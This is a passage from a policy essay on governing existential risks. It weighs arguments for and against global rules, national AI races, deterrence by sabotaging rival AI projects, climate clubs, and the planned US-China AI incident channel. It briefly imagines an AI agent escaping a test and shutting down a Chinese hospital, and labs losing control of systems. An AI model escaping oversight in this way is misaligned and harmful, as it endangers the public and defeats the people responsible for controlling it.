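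He does say the guidelines might work because computer scientists could accept them to avoid stricter government regulation. This requires them to believe that governments would otherwise act. Yet he has argued that states are unlikely to agree on binding rules and that officials would struggle to detect forbidden AI experiments, so by his account the threat is weak. A more consistent position would be that codes work when scientists have an interest in following them and fail when one laboratory can gain a great deal by breaking them. That position would allow some global governance and require judging each code separately instead of dismissing them in general.

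A second problem is that Lerner defines global governance broadly, counting the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Paris climate agreement and the World Trade Organization, but several of his objections apply only to a single central institution. One is groupthink, which he describes as a danger of a response "entrusted to a single institution". A treaty that banned one kind of experiment would lose the knowledge those experiments might have produced, but it would not centralise all thinking about the danger, because each country would keep its own scientists, intelligence services and research on defences.

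The objection from accountability is also weaker against treaties. As Lerner points out, the American constitution expressly provides for them and requires the Senate's consent. Voters can remove senators who approve a bad treaty, but could not remove the global elite he fears. Of his six objections, infeasibility applies most directly to ordinary treaties, because it concerns whether governments will sign and obey them.

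While defending decentralisation, Lerner concedes that if an apocalyptic health crisis struck, "a decisive cure is most likely to come through centralized government planning". He adds that top-down planning would have difficulty once the crisis was out of control, and that he does not mean to settle the matter. The concession is compatible with his preference for nation-states, since a national government could do the planning. It fits less well with his praise of small, independent teams. The Manhattan Project, which he offers as a model, was a large organisation under central direction. He seems to want many centres of power, each able to impose a plan at home, but he does not explain why groupthink would be harmful in a global institution and tolerable in a powerful national one.

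Lerner also describes a global authority as both incapable of decisive action and a possible Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful state. These fears do not strictly contradict each other, since an organisation can be slow in an emergency and oppressive the rest of the time, but they tend to apply to different designs. A council in which every state has a veto would often be paralysed and would find it hard to tyrannise anyone, while a world police force could be quick and dangerous. Someone who proposes such a council should therefore not have to answer the objection that a world police force could become tyrannical.

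### The strong thesis and the modest thesis

The article contains two different conclusions. In the abstract, which he posted in June 2017, Lerner claims that nation-states are "best able to respond to any existential threats". This strong thesis means that global governance is worse than leaving matters to separate countries, whatever the danger. In his final pages, Lerner claims only that the case for global governance "is not self-evident", even for such threats, and that the harm it might do to liberty cannot be "wholly discounted". Someone who accepts this modest thesis must weigh the possible harms before deciding, but could still favour a treaty.

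Another claim becomes weaker between the abstract and the conclusion. In the abstract, Lerner claims that a global sovereign is more likely than nation-states to threaten "humanity's future", but in the last sentence of the article he claims that it is more likely to threaten "human liberty". The later claim is easier to defend, because a world government could endanger freedom more than separate states do while making a nuclear war between them less likely. Einstein accepted roughly this trade.

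Lerner cannot establish the strong thesis by showing that global governance is infeasible. If an agreement has a small chance p of success, its expected gain, p × (B − C), is small but still positive as long as the benefits (B) exceed the costs (C). (Lerner does not develop the argument that a failed agreement could harm the states that kept to it.) To show that global governance is worse, he would have to show that C is larger than B. His objections about groupthink, decentralisation, redundancy and rivalry are real reasons to lower B or raise C, but he does not estimate by how much.

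They also deal mainly with finding solutions, such as a cure or a better forecast. Independent teams have an advantage there because one success may be enough. The argument from externalities, however, concerns restraint. One country's recklessness can harm everyone, and adding more independent actors does not make any of them more careful. Even if Lerner were right about every advantage of separate research, governments might still need a common rule banning certain experiments.

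Tyranny is the harm that could support the strong thesis. If a world government with powers of enforcement had a substantial chance of becoming a permanent despotism, C could exceed even a very large B. Lerner gives reasons to fear this but doesn't estimate its likelihood, and he allows that failing to address catastrophic threats might be worse. If he added evidence about how likely despotism is, his reasoning could justify rejecting a powerful global sovereign, but it would not justify rejecting the Non-Proliferation Treaty or a code of laboratory safety.

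Lerner's own uncertainty is a further obstacle to his conclusion. He writes that it is virtually impossible to assign a probability to a supervolcanic eruption or to runaway global warming, and that nobody can judge whether humanity is in more danger now than it was 5,000 years ago. Without an estimate of the dangers, he cannot know that the benefits of reducing them are smaller than the costs. Advocates who claim that the benefits must be larger have the same problem. The uncertainty is consistent with his statement, in the section on decentralisation, that people must analyse costs and benefits "in each circumstance", but that statement is hard to reconcile with a verdict about every existential threat.

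The modest thesis follows if even some of Lerner's objections are sound. If it is right, a global danger does not by itself justify a global institution, and anyone who proposes one has to explain what independent research would be lost and who could remove the officials in charge. Many advocates, from Einstein to Scher and colleagues, already admit that their proposals have serious drawbacks. They disagree with Lerner about whether the danger is large enough to justify accepting them.

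## The case for national competition and deterrence

Lerner's modest thesis is only that advocates should justify a global institution before they build one. Other critics go further, arguing that national strength, or even rivalry, protects people better than common rules would. Some defend sovereignty itself. Some believe that mutual fear keeps governments careful, and others worry that restraint would leave a dangerous technology to the least scrupulous country. These critics often oppose the same treaties, but their goals can conflict. Those who trust mutual fear want rivals to stay roughly balanced, for example, while those who fear an unscrupulous rival want one side to stay ahead.

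### Sovereignty as protection

The American scholar Jeremy Rabkin defends sovereignty in *The Case for Sovereignty* (2004) and *Law Without Nations?* (2005). He argues that law protects people only where somebody can enforce it, and that only states have the courts, police, armies and loyal citizens to enforce it. An international body without these can restrain only the governments that take its rules seriously, so it can't protect anyone from the rest. Rabkin accepts the older kind of international law, in which independent states make agreements for mutual benefit and judge for themselves whether the others have kept them. He objects to bodies that claim authority over how a government rules at home, partly because voters can't control those bodies.

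John Bolton, an American diplomat who later became national security adviser, made a more combative version of the argument in *Should We Take Global Governance Seriously?* (2000). He divided the debate between "Americanists" and "Globalists" and warned that treaties and international organisations were eroding the United States' constitutional independence and its freedom to act abroad. In 2001, soon after he took charge of arms control at the State Department, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the treaty banning biological weapons. American officials said inspectors would miss cheats but might expose defence and business secrets. Bolton preferred arrangements like the Proliferation Security Initiative of 2003, in which willing countries intercept shipments of weapons materials under their own laws, without a headquarters or secretariat.

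This initiative would count as global governance under Lerner's broad definition, but Rabkin and Bolton reject only authority above the state. Their argument is strongest when the threat is an enemy that an army can deter or defeat. It is weaker when the threat is an accident in a foreign laboratory, because a government can then only close its borders and prepare a vaccine.

### Nuclear weapons and careful leaders

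The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that a world government would be more dangerous than separate states. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he wrote that the prospect of world government would be "an invitation to prepare for world civil war", because states would fight harder to control the central authority the more power it had. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he argued that fear of nuclear retaliation could keep the peace between states.

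Leaders start conventional wars when they expect to win with bearable losses, and they often misjudge. Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make such misjudgements less likely to lead to war. A leader who is 95 per cent sure that a surprise attack would destroy all of an enemy's warheads still risks losing his own capital, and hardly any conquest is worth that risk. A small arsenal is therefore enough to deter an attack if some of it would survive. Waltz concluded that a slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries would be better than either no spread or a rapid one.

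Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, replied to Waltz in their joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate* (1995). He argued that large organisations with their own routines and interests handle the weapons, whereas Waltz treats a state as a single careful person. Stable deterrence requires that no state attacks a rival that is still building its arsenal, that both sides protect enough weapons to retaliate, and that nobody launches by accident or without permission. Sagan doubted that military organisations could meet these conditions reliably. Some American officers in the early 1950s, for instance, wanted to attack the Soviet Union before its arsenal grew.

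His evidence about accidents comes mostly from *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of American near-disasters. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters, believing that war had begun. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

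Waltz answered that no such incident had led to war, and that fear gives people a reason to improve their safeguards. The record cannot settle the dispute. If a nuclear war had a 1 per cent chance of starting each year, the world would still have about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one for eighty years. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons. Sagan took this as evidence that the weapons had not made Pakistan's planners careful, but Waltz pointed out that the fighting stayed limited.

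Even if Waltz is right, he has explained only why states might avoid attacking each other. Deterrence requires an attacker whom others can identify and punish, so it does little to prevent a laboratory leak, an attack by a terrorist group without territory, or a war that begins with a false alarm.

### The argument from leadership

*Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010) argues that governments would find a worldwide ban on advanced AI or battlefield robots almost impossible to enforce, and that countries that respected the ban would fall behind those that secretly broke it. McGinnis still wanted governments to fund research on AI that would not harm people, so that safe systems would arrive before dangerous ones.

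In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States and its allies must build superintelligence before China does, because he expected it to give its owner a decisive military advantage. He thought a comfortable lead would also make AI safer, because the leader could use some of that time for extra safety work, whereas neither country could risk pausing in a close race. He criticised American AI companies for guarding their secrets so poorly that the United States could lose its lead to Chinese theft. He wanted the United States, once its lead was secure, to offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for limits on what they built.

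A simple inequality shows what this argument depends on. Suppose a country is considering whether to pause its AI projects. Let q be the chance that a rival carries on regardless, L the harm the country would suffer if that rival took the lead, and R the expected harm from accidents that the pause would prevent. Pausing is a mistake if q × L is greater than R. If L is 100 and R is 20, the country should continue whenever it thinks the rival has more than a 20 per cent chance of carrying on. (In reality R would also shrink if the rival carried on, which strengthens the case against pausing alone.)

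This is a good reason to refuse to stop alone, but a weaker reason to refuse an agreement with inspections, which are meant to reduce q. The leadership argument therefore depends heavily on such agreements being infeasible. If they were feasible, the United States and China could both stop without either losing its place.

Some people who favour a slowdown accept part of the argument. According to Chen (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in September 2026 but wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead over China. Chen's article, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, appeared in a Chinese state newspaper.

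### Deterring AI projects

A race for leadership would be unstable if the losing country could attack the winner's data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, builds a strategy on this possibility. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

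Hendrycks and colleagues suppose that one state makes an all-out attempt to build superintelligence. If it loses control of the system, every other country is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate its rivals. The rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeds, first through spying and covert sabotage, then through open cyberattacks, and in the extreme case through missile strikes. A government that expects this response has little reason to make the attempt, and it could not easily protect itself. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and an insider could still sabotage it.

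"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. It also rejects a policy of no restrictions, which would let terrorists obtain dangerous systems. It disagrees with much of Aschenbrenner's plan as well, because it opposes an American project to win a monopoly. It argues that satellites would easily spot the site and that China would not stand by while the United States finished.

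Deterrence of this kind could begin without a treaty, but Hendrycks and colleagues think governments would have to work to maintain it. They want governments to say in advance how they would respond to different projects, to place data centres far from cities, and to accept inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless commercial service. They cite the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They also want countries to track advanced AI chips and keep them from terrorists. Their strategy therefore includes a good deal of cooperation, backed by the threat of sabotage.

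*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising because it would slow both sides, but argues that it would probably only delay advanced AI. Deterrence could also lead to military conflict. If developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the resulting standoff would be dangerously unstable.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak because both sides can recognise a nuclear explosion, whereas a forbidden training run may look much like ordinary commercial work. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about AI systems that carry out AI research entirely on their own, but companies could approach that point gradually, as people check less and less of the work. One government might see a routine product where another sees a bid for domination. The threat is more likely to prevent a disaster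 if the two governments have negotiated an agreement on what is forbidden.

### The American rejection of global AI rules

The Trump administration combines the arguments from sovereignty and leadership. Vice President J. D. Vance told an international summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". Fifty-eight countries endorsed a declaration on AI there, but the United States and Britain declined to sign it, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT World. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, subtitled "Winning the Race", the administration made global dominance in AI its main goal. The plan also includes research on how to control AI systems and tests for national security risks, but it leaves this work to Americans.

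Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, brought this policy to the UN Security Council in September 2025. He rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports. He also called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

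Kratsios (2026) gave fuller reasons five months later in New Delhi, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He argues that AI governance "must be local" because different peoples have different needs. He claims that rules about speculative dangers protect established companies and shut developing countries out, and that centralised control in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely. He compares AI to nuclear power, which he thinks the world abandoned for decades out of fear. His point about local needs is persuasive for schools, languages and copyright, but much less so for an AI system that breaks into computers in another country, because the people it harms did not choose the rules its developer followed.

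Kratsios's localism is also hard to reconcile with American trade policy. He said in Delhi that the United States did not want to impose global standards, but CSIS describes the administration's order on AI exports as an attempt to spread American technology, standards and governance models around the world.

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. He also rejected global government and promised to oppose global taxes, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026). No leading AI proposal at the UN that month would have created a global government or global taxes.

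Trump dismissed the warnings about AI on the ground that the same people had exaggerated the danger of global warming. Like Lerner's account of why scientists favour global solutions, this does not show whether the warnings are true. It is also a poor description of some of the people giving them, such as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who have built businesses on the technology. Both were on the Security Council's schedule for the next day, as Roytburg (2026) points out in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

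Trump has not opposed every international safeguard. In his 2025 speech to the General Assembly, he proposed an AI system to help verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role, according to dwkcommentaries' *President Trump Addresses the United Nations*. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI but said that people must manage its "bad elements" very carefully. He seems more willing to accept common rules for dangerous uses of biology than for a technology in which his country leads.

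### Who would write the rules

American critics of global governance also fear that China would use the United Nations to shape rules in its own favour. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) describe Chinese proposals since 2023 that promise developing countries a fairer share of AI. They argue that Chinese officials understand safety largely as the security of the regime. One Chinese safety test, for example, checks how a model handles "sensitive politics", including territorial claims and historical questions. If such tests became international standards, Chinese companies would already meet them, while American companies would face extra costs and awkward political choices.

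China has a receptive audience. A UN advisory body found that 118 of the UN's 193 members had no part in seven major AI governance initiatives, according to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026). Russia wrote the draft resolution that a UN committee approved that November, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-authors. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that the resolution's supporters wanted to widen poorer countries' access to AI and stop a few companies and states from monopolising it, and that Western governments objected especially to the passages on sharing technology.

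The vote shows that the United States and its allies can lose in a body where every country has one vote. Losing there has little effect on them, though, because General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations, and the United States can veto binding measures in the Security Council. The worry about China is a reason to examine who writes a rule and who can block it. Wong and Fedasiuk concede that much of China's diplomacy may be for show, but unlike Trump, they want the United States to take part in these forums, because its absence makes China's work easier.

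### Disputes over the AI race

Politicians from both American parties say that the United States is in a race with China. The Republican senator Ted Cruz uses this claim to argue against European-style regulation, and the Democrat Chuck Schumer has warned that a country that falls behind in AI will fall behind everywhere. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said that moving too slowly is riskier than using AI systems whose goals imperfectly match their users'. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, which quotes all three, rejects the idea of a race that the country must win at all costs, both as a description and as a guide to policy.

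Most competition in AI lacks the finish line and single winner of a typical race. A company with the second-best system can still sell it, and a hospital in Ohio loses nothing when a hospital in Wuhan gets a better diagnostic tool. Military competition is closer to a race because armies care about relative strength, but even there a lead may be temporary. The comparison fits best if superintelligence would give the first country to build it a permanent advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks something like this is likely. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that it could happen but expect rivals to intervene first.

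Even if there is a race, American progress may be helping China keep up. Chinese developers use distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger American ones. Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) cites Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who says they do this because China is short of computing power, with about a tenth of what America has. He compares the two countries to a speedboat and the water-skier it tows, which implies that China would slow down if the United States did.

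The analogy weakens the claim that American restraint would simply give China the lead, but a skier who lets go of the rope sinks, whereas Chinese companies could keep improving their models on their own, though more slowly. The United States might also cut the rope by guarding its best models more closely, as Aschenbrenner recommends, and moving faster would then widen the gap. Sheehan's point counts most against the policy of racing ahead while selling wide access to the resulting models.

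Critics of the race, including Chinese experts whom Chen quotes, also argue that winning it would not remove the danger of an accident. China has an interest in slowing the country ahead of it, but that does not affect the argument's logic. Suppose that American and Chinese developers each have a 5 per cent chance of losing control of a system in a way that harms everyone. If these chances are independent, the combined risk is almost 10 per cent, whichever country finishes first. Victory would reduce that risk only if the winner then stopped the loser from continuing, by agreement or by force, and even then the winner's own 5 per cent risk would remain.

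Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that competing governments would tolerate a risk of more than one in ten from AI if they thought the alternative was defeat. Whether rivalry has made developers less careful is an empirical question, but a government that considers defeat as bad as extinction has a reason to accept that risk.

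### Different rules without a race

National competition and letting each country make its own laws are separate policies, though defenders of competition often treat them as the same. Rivals can compete under shared rules, as motor-racing teams do, and countries that are not rivals can have different laws on embryo research. Lerner's argument that people learn by comparing the results of different rules supports variety in law, but it does not require any country to seek dominance in technology. A country can also regulate strictly while it competes. China introduced its first major AI regulations in 2021, as Business Standard notes, and its companies have continued to compete.

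A TRT World commentary is nearly as pessimistic about global rules as Trump is. It argues that broad, enforceable limits on AI are almost impossible because no major power will slow down or accept the necessary surveillance, but that capable governments can still regulate AI at home. It recommends that they do so while seeking narrow agreements on the worst dangers, such as one to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. A person can therefore share the sovereigntists' doubts about a world regulator without concluding that their own country should race.

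National regulators also need expertise and access to the systems they regulate. TRT World points out that a government whose important AI systems run on foreign companies' servers may be unable to inspect or change them. Kratsios proposes selling countries American equipment that they can run within their own borders. That would give their regulators more access, but the countries would still depend on American suppliers for new chips and models. If one or two countries dominate AI, many others may keep the legal right to make different rules but lose much of their ability to enforce them.

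## The case for limited agreements among a few states

A government that distrusts both global authorities and arms races can still make agreements with a few others. Bolton liked the Proliferation Security Initiative for this reason. Supporters of limited agreements want governments to begin with the countries that are willing, or those that matter most, instead of waiting for everyone. Scholars developed the idea largely for climate change, after years of talks among nearly all countries had achieved little.

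### Many centres of decision

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009), in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, argued against waiting for a single worldwide solution. In a polycentric approach, many decision-makers, from households and cities to national governments, would each cut emissions in their own way while learning from one another. Cole (2015), in *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy*, credits her with drawing scholars' attention to policies below the global level.

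Ostrom disputed the standard theory of free-riding, which implies that people will cut emissions only if a global regulator makes them. With two colleagues, she reviewed field studies and laboratory experiments on shared resources. They found plenty of free-riding, but surprisingly many people cooperated, and many communities had made and kept their own rules. People cooperated more when they trusted others to do their share.

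Ostrom added that cutting emissions can also bring local benefits. For example, a family that insulates its house pays less for heating regardless of what other countries do. She cited an estimate that families could cut their emissions by around 30 per cent through better insulation and more efficient cars. Most had not done so, which suggests that local benefits are often too small or too slow to change what people do.

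Ostrom did not oppose treaties, but she thought a global agreement might fail without national and local efforts behind it, and that trying different measures would show which ones worked. Her evidence comes mainly from small and medium-sized groups, which weakens her case. Villagers who share a forest can see who is cutting too many trees, but strangers on different continents cannot watch each other this way. Her approach also suits weakest-link problems such as laboratory safety less well than aggregate-effort problems such as emissions, where a city that acts alone still helps a little.

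### How a climate club works

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus was more pessimistic about free-riding. He blamed it for the failure of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which expired in 2012, "largely unnoticed and mourned by few", as he wrote in *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* (Issues in Science and Technology). He made the same criticism of the Paris agreement in *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (Foreign Affairs, 2020).

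In Nordhaus's simplest model, a country that acts alone sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output multiplied by the harm that a ton of carbon dioxide does worldwide. If a ton does $100 of harm and the country produces a tenth of world output, it charges $10, because the other $90 of harm falls on foreigners. Ten equal countries would each charge a tenth of the right price. With countries' actual shares of world output, the average price is about 12 per cent of the right one.

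Small voluntary groups improve on this only slightly. Two equal countries that take each other's losses into account will double their carbon prices, and neither gains by leaving. But as a group grows, its members have to charge higher prices, while any member that leaves saves money and still gets most of the benefit of the others' cuts. In the model with identical countries, only groups of two or three are stable. Ten countries would form five pairs and reach a fifth of the right price.

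Nordhaus's solution is to make staying out expensive. Members of the club agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a ton, and each decides whether to reach it through a tax, tradable permits or both. They then charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside the club, regardless of the goods' carbon content, because the tariff is meant to persuade governments to join.

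Suppose a country would price its emissions at $5 a ton if left alone, and each extra dollar cuts them by a million tons a year. Joining a club with a $25 price means cutting another 20 million tons a year. These cuts cost the country $300 million and spare it $100 million of climate damage, so joining would lose it $200 million. But if it sells $10 billion of goods to the club each year and its exporters have to absorb a 3 per cent tariff, staying out would cost it $300 million, so it does better to join.

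If the club's carbon price is $50 instead, the same country loses just over $1 billion by joining, and it will join only if the tariff exceeds 10 per cent. Doubling the carbon price makes joining five times as costly because the country makes the cheapest emissions cuts first.

Nordhaus's fuller calculations show a similar pattern. With no tariff, the only stable groups are those that hardly cut emissions. A fairly low tariff brings high participation, provided the carbon price is no more than $50 a ton. However, he assumed that governments pursue their national economic interest and ignore ideology, and he called the club an idealised blueprint that would never exist in its pure form. World Trade Organization rules are a further obstacle, since they generally forbid members to charge some countries higher tariffs than others. The G7, a group of rich democracies, founded a Climate Club in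 2022 but left out the tariff on outsiders, which was the incentive to join in Nordhaus's design.

### A smaller circle for AI

Small groups of countries achieve little in Nordhaus's model because most of the pollution comes from outside each group. Frontier AI is much more concentrated than pollution. According to a White House report cited in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), the United States has 74 per cent of the world's computing power. Its closest rival is China, so an agreement between the two would cover most of the dangerous activity, at least for now.

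Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a three-step approach to such an agreement in September 2026. AI companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them and check whether their safeguards functioned. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate the pace of development, but only within their lead over China. Finally, democratic and authoritarian governments would cooperate worldwide.

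Amodei divides this last step into levels of increasing difficulty. Governments might begin by prohibiting certain dangerous uses of AI. They could then test models for acute risks, set up a global standards body, and perhaps limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. He considers a limit on the overall pace of AI much harder to achieve, because whoever broke it could gain so much.

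Kumari reports that he requires any global agreement either to be strictly verifiable or to have terms so narrow that a party that cheats would not gain an overwhelming military advantage. This condition answers the argument from leadership, because verification reduces q, the chance that a rival carries on, and narrow terms reduce L, the harm if it does.

Amodei's second step is the least secure. Companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law, which exists to stop rivals from restricting what they sell. He also wants tighter controls on selling chips to China, to lengthen the American lead. That would give the democracies more time for safety work but Beijing less reason to trust them at the third step.

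Others, such as the Indian Express columnist, would sort AI systems into layers, with strict verification only for the most capable. Inspectors would then need to visit only a few large data centres, and most companies would face no inspections.

The difficulty is deciding where the top layer begins. Kumari, citing the measurement company Larridin, reports that some Chinese models can handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks Larridin tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American ones. American models remain ahead on the hardest tasks. If systems just below that threshold soon become able to cause a disaster, governments will have to keep lowering it and inspect a growing number of places.

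### The American and Chinese incident channel

The United States and China have begun with something much smaller than Amodei's third step. They held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks that September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue it and to set up a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would resume by November.

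The channel could prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital in China. Chinese officials might think this was deliberate and retaliate, unless the Americans quickly warned them that it was an accident. The warning would help only if the Chinese officials believed it, and they might not, because a government that had ordered the attack could say the same thing.

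Much of the work on the planned US-China channel for AI incidents has to happen within each country first. The consultant Paul Triolo, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, points out that each government would need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. They announced the channel without saying when it would open, what would count as an incident or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

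In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go beyond Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

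The new promise is fragile. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The United States also tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips in the week of the summit.

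It is unclear whether the AI dialogue itself met again by the November deadline. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed a session for the 27th, but no public account of a meeting has emerged. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought that September's modest results might already be close to the most that US-China relations could support. In terms of p × (B − C), the channel has a fairly high p because it requires little. C is low, and B is also low unless there is a crisis in which a quick warning matters.

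### Objections from both sides

Advocates of global rules object that a club leaves outsiders free to cause the disaster. Small outsiders matter little for climate change, but a single laboratory outside the club might be enough to cause a catastrophe with an engineered pathogen. Penalties for staying out also work only while they outweigh the gains. A 3 per cent tariff would hardly deter a government that expected superintelligence to make it the dominant military power.

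A club of AI powers could threaten to withhold chips, which would hurt more, but the threat weakens as the target learns to make its own. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they can still buy under licence because China is trying to build its own supply. He also thinks China is probably many years behind, so the threat may keep some force for a while.

They also complain that affected countries get no voice. Kumari warns that countries outside the two leading powers may have to live within systems shaped by decisions they did not make. The leaders who signed the September call would have little say over an American and Chinese standard for testing AI, although an accident could harm their citizens as much as anyone's. When a reporter asked whether the bilateral talks would be enough for global governance, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman answered that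 the UN should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Supporters argue that an agreement between the main developers can protect people who had no part in it, and that adding members may delay it or weaken its terms. This argument is persuasive for a warning channel, which takes nothing from outsiders, but less so for rules on who may buy chips or train a large model, because two leading powers could use safety as an excuse to keep others behind.

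Defenders of sovereignty worry that a club will coerce countries into joining. Nordhaus's tariff is meant to make refusal costly, so a poor country that depends on exports may have little real choice. Members can answer that deciding whom to trade with, and on what terms, is part of their own sovereignty. The Trump administration would have difficulty disputing this, because it restricts chip exports to China for its own reasons.

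Clubs also tend to grow. Six countries agreed in 1951 to manage their coal and steel together, and their community developed into the European Union, which has 27 members and a court whose rulings override national law. Critics such as Rabkin fear this kind of gradual transfer of authority, but each government consented to the steps along the way, and Britain was able to leave. Nordhaus wants his club to grow, because it can stop most free-riding only if most large economies join. A sovereigntist could more comfortably accept an agreement with a narrow subject, an expiry date and no penalty for outsiders, but it would do less to change outsiders' behavior.

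### Which of Lerner's objections remain

Lerner's objections about groupthink and redundancy largely do not apply to a limited agreement because, like an ordinary treaty, it leaves each country free to judge the danger for itself. They apply more if the members share one set of tests for dangerous AI, because a flaw in those tests could mislead all of them at once.

His defence of decentralisation applies to some designs more than others. Nordhaus would let each country choose how to reach the carbon price, which leaves room for experiments, but his tariff would discourage countries from trying to do without a carbon price. Lerner's point about the pursuit of glory is a weak objection to an incident channel, since companies that report accidents can compete as hard as before. It is a stronger objection to Amodei's second step, in which rival companies would slow down together, because that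 might delay useful discoveries.

The accountability objection also applies to limited agreements, though in a different form. Voters in a member country can punish the politicians who joined, but only if they know what those politicians agreed to, which is difficult when two presidents reach an unwritten understanding. People in countries outside the agreement cannot vote against those politicians, even when its penalties fall on them.

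An agreement among a few states is more feasible than a global one because two governments can agree more easily than nearly two hundred. But the two governments that matter most for AI, those of the United States and China, are also each other's main rivals, and each would still have to believe that it would catch the other cheating.

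## Would states agree to limits, and could breaches be detected?

Lerner argues that limits are infeasible because governments have different stakes and so too little reason to accept them, and because officials could not find banned experiments. The two claims are connected, since a government that expects to catch cheats has more reason to sign.

### Unequal stakes

Lerner supports the first claim with history. A changing climate and drought hastened the decline of the Maya, but warmer weather between 1000 and 1400 helped England, France and Spain by expanding their farmland. He expects future warming to benefit some countries too, possibly including Russia and Canada.

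Economists disagree about whether cold countries would gain from warming. In *Global Non-Linear Effect of Temperature on Economic Production* (2015), Burke, Hsiang and Miguel compared countries' growth in warm and cool years and found that output peaks at an average temperature of about 13°C. They estimated that unchecked warming would make about three-quarters of countries poorer in 2100 than without it, but Russia and Canada richer. In *Long-Term Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Change* (2021), Kahn, Mohaddes and colleagues instead measured how far temperatures departed from each country's usual levels. They projected losses almost everywhere, including about 9 per cent of income in Russia and 13 per cent in Canada by 2100 if emissions stay high.

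Such estimates can be fragile. In December 2025 Nature retracted a prominent study of global damage from warming. Other economists had shown that leaving out Uzbekistan alone cut the projected loss of world output in 2100 from 62 per cent to 23 per cent. A Russian official who wants to do nothing can still cite a respectable estimate, but he can't be confident that his country would gain. Even in Yakutsk, Lerner's example of a city with nothing to fear from warming, buildings crack when the frozen ground beneath them thaws.

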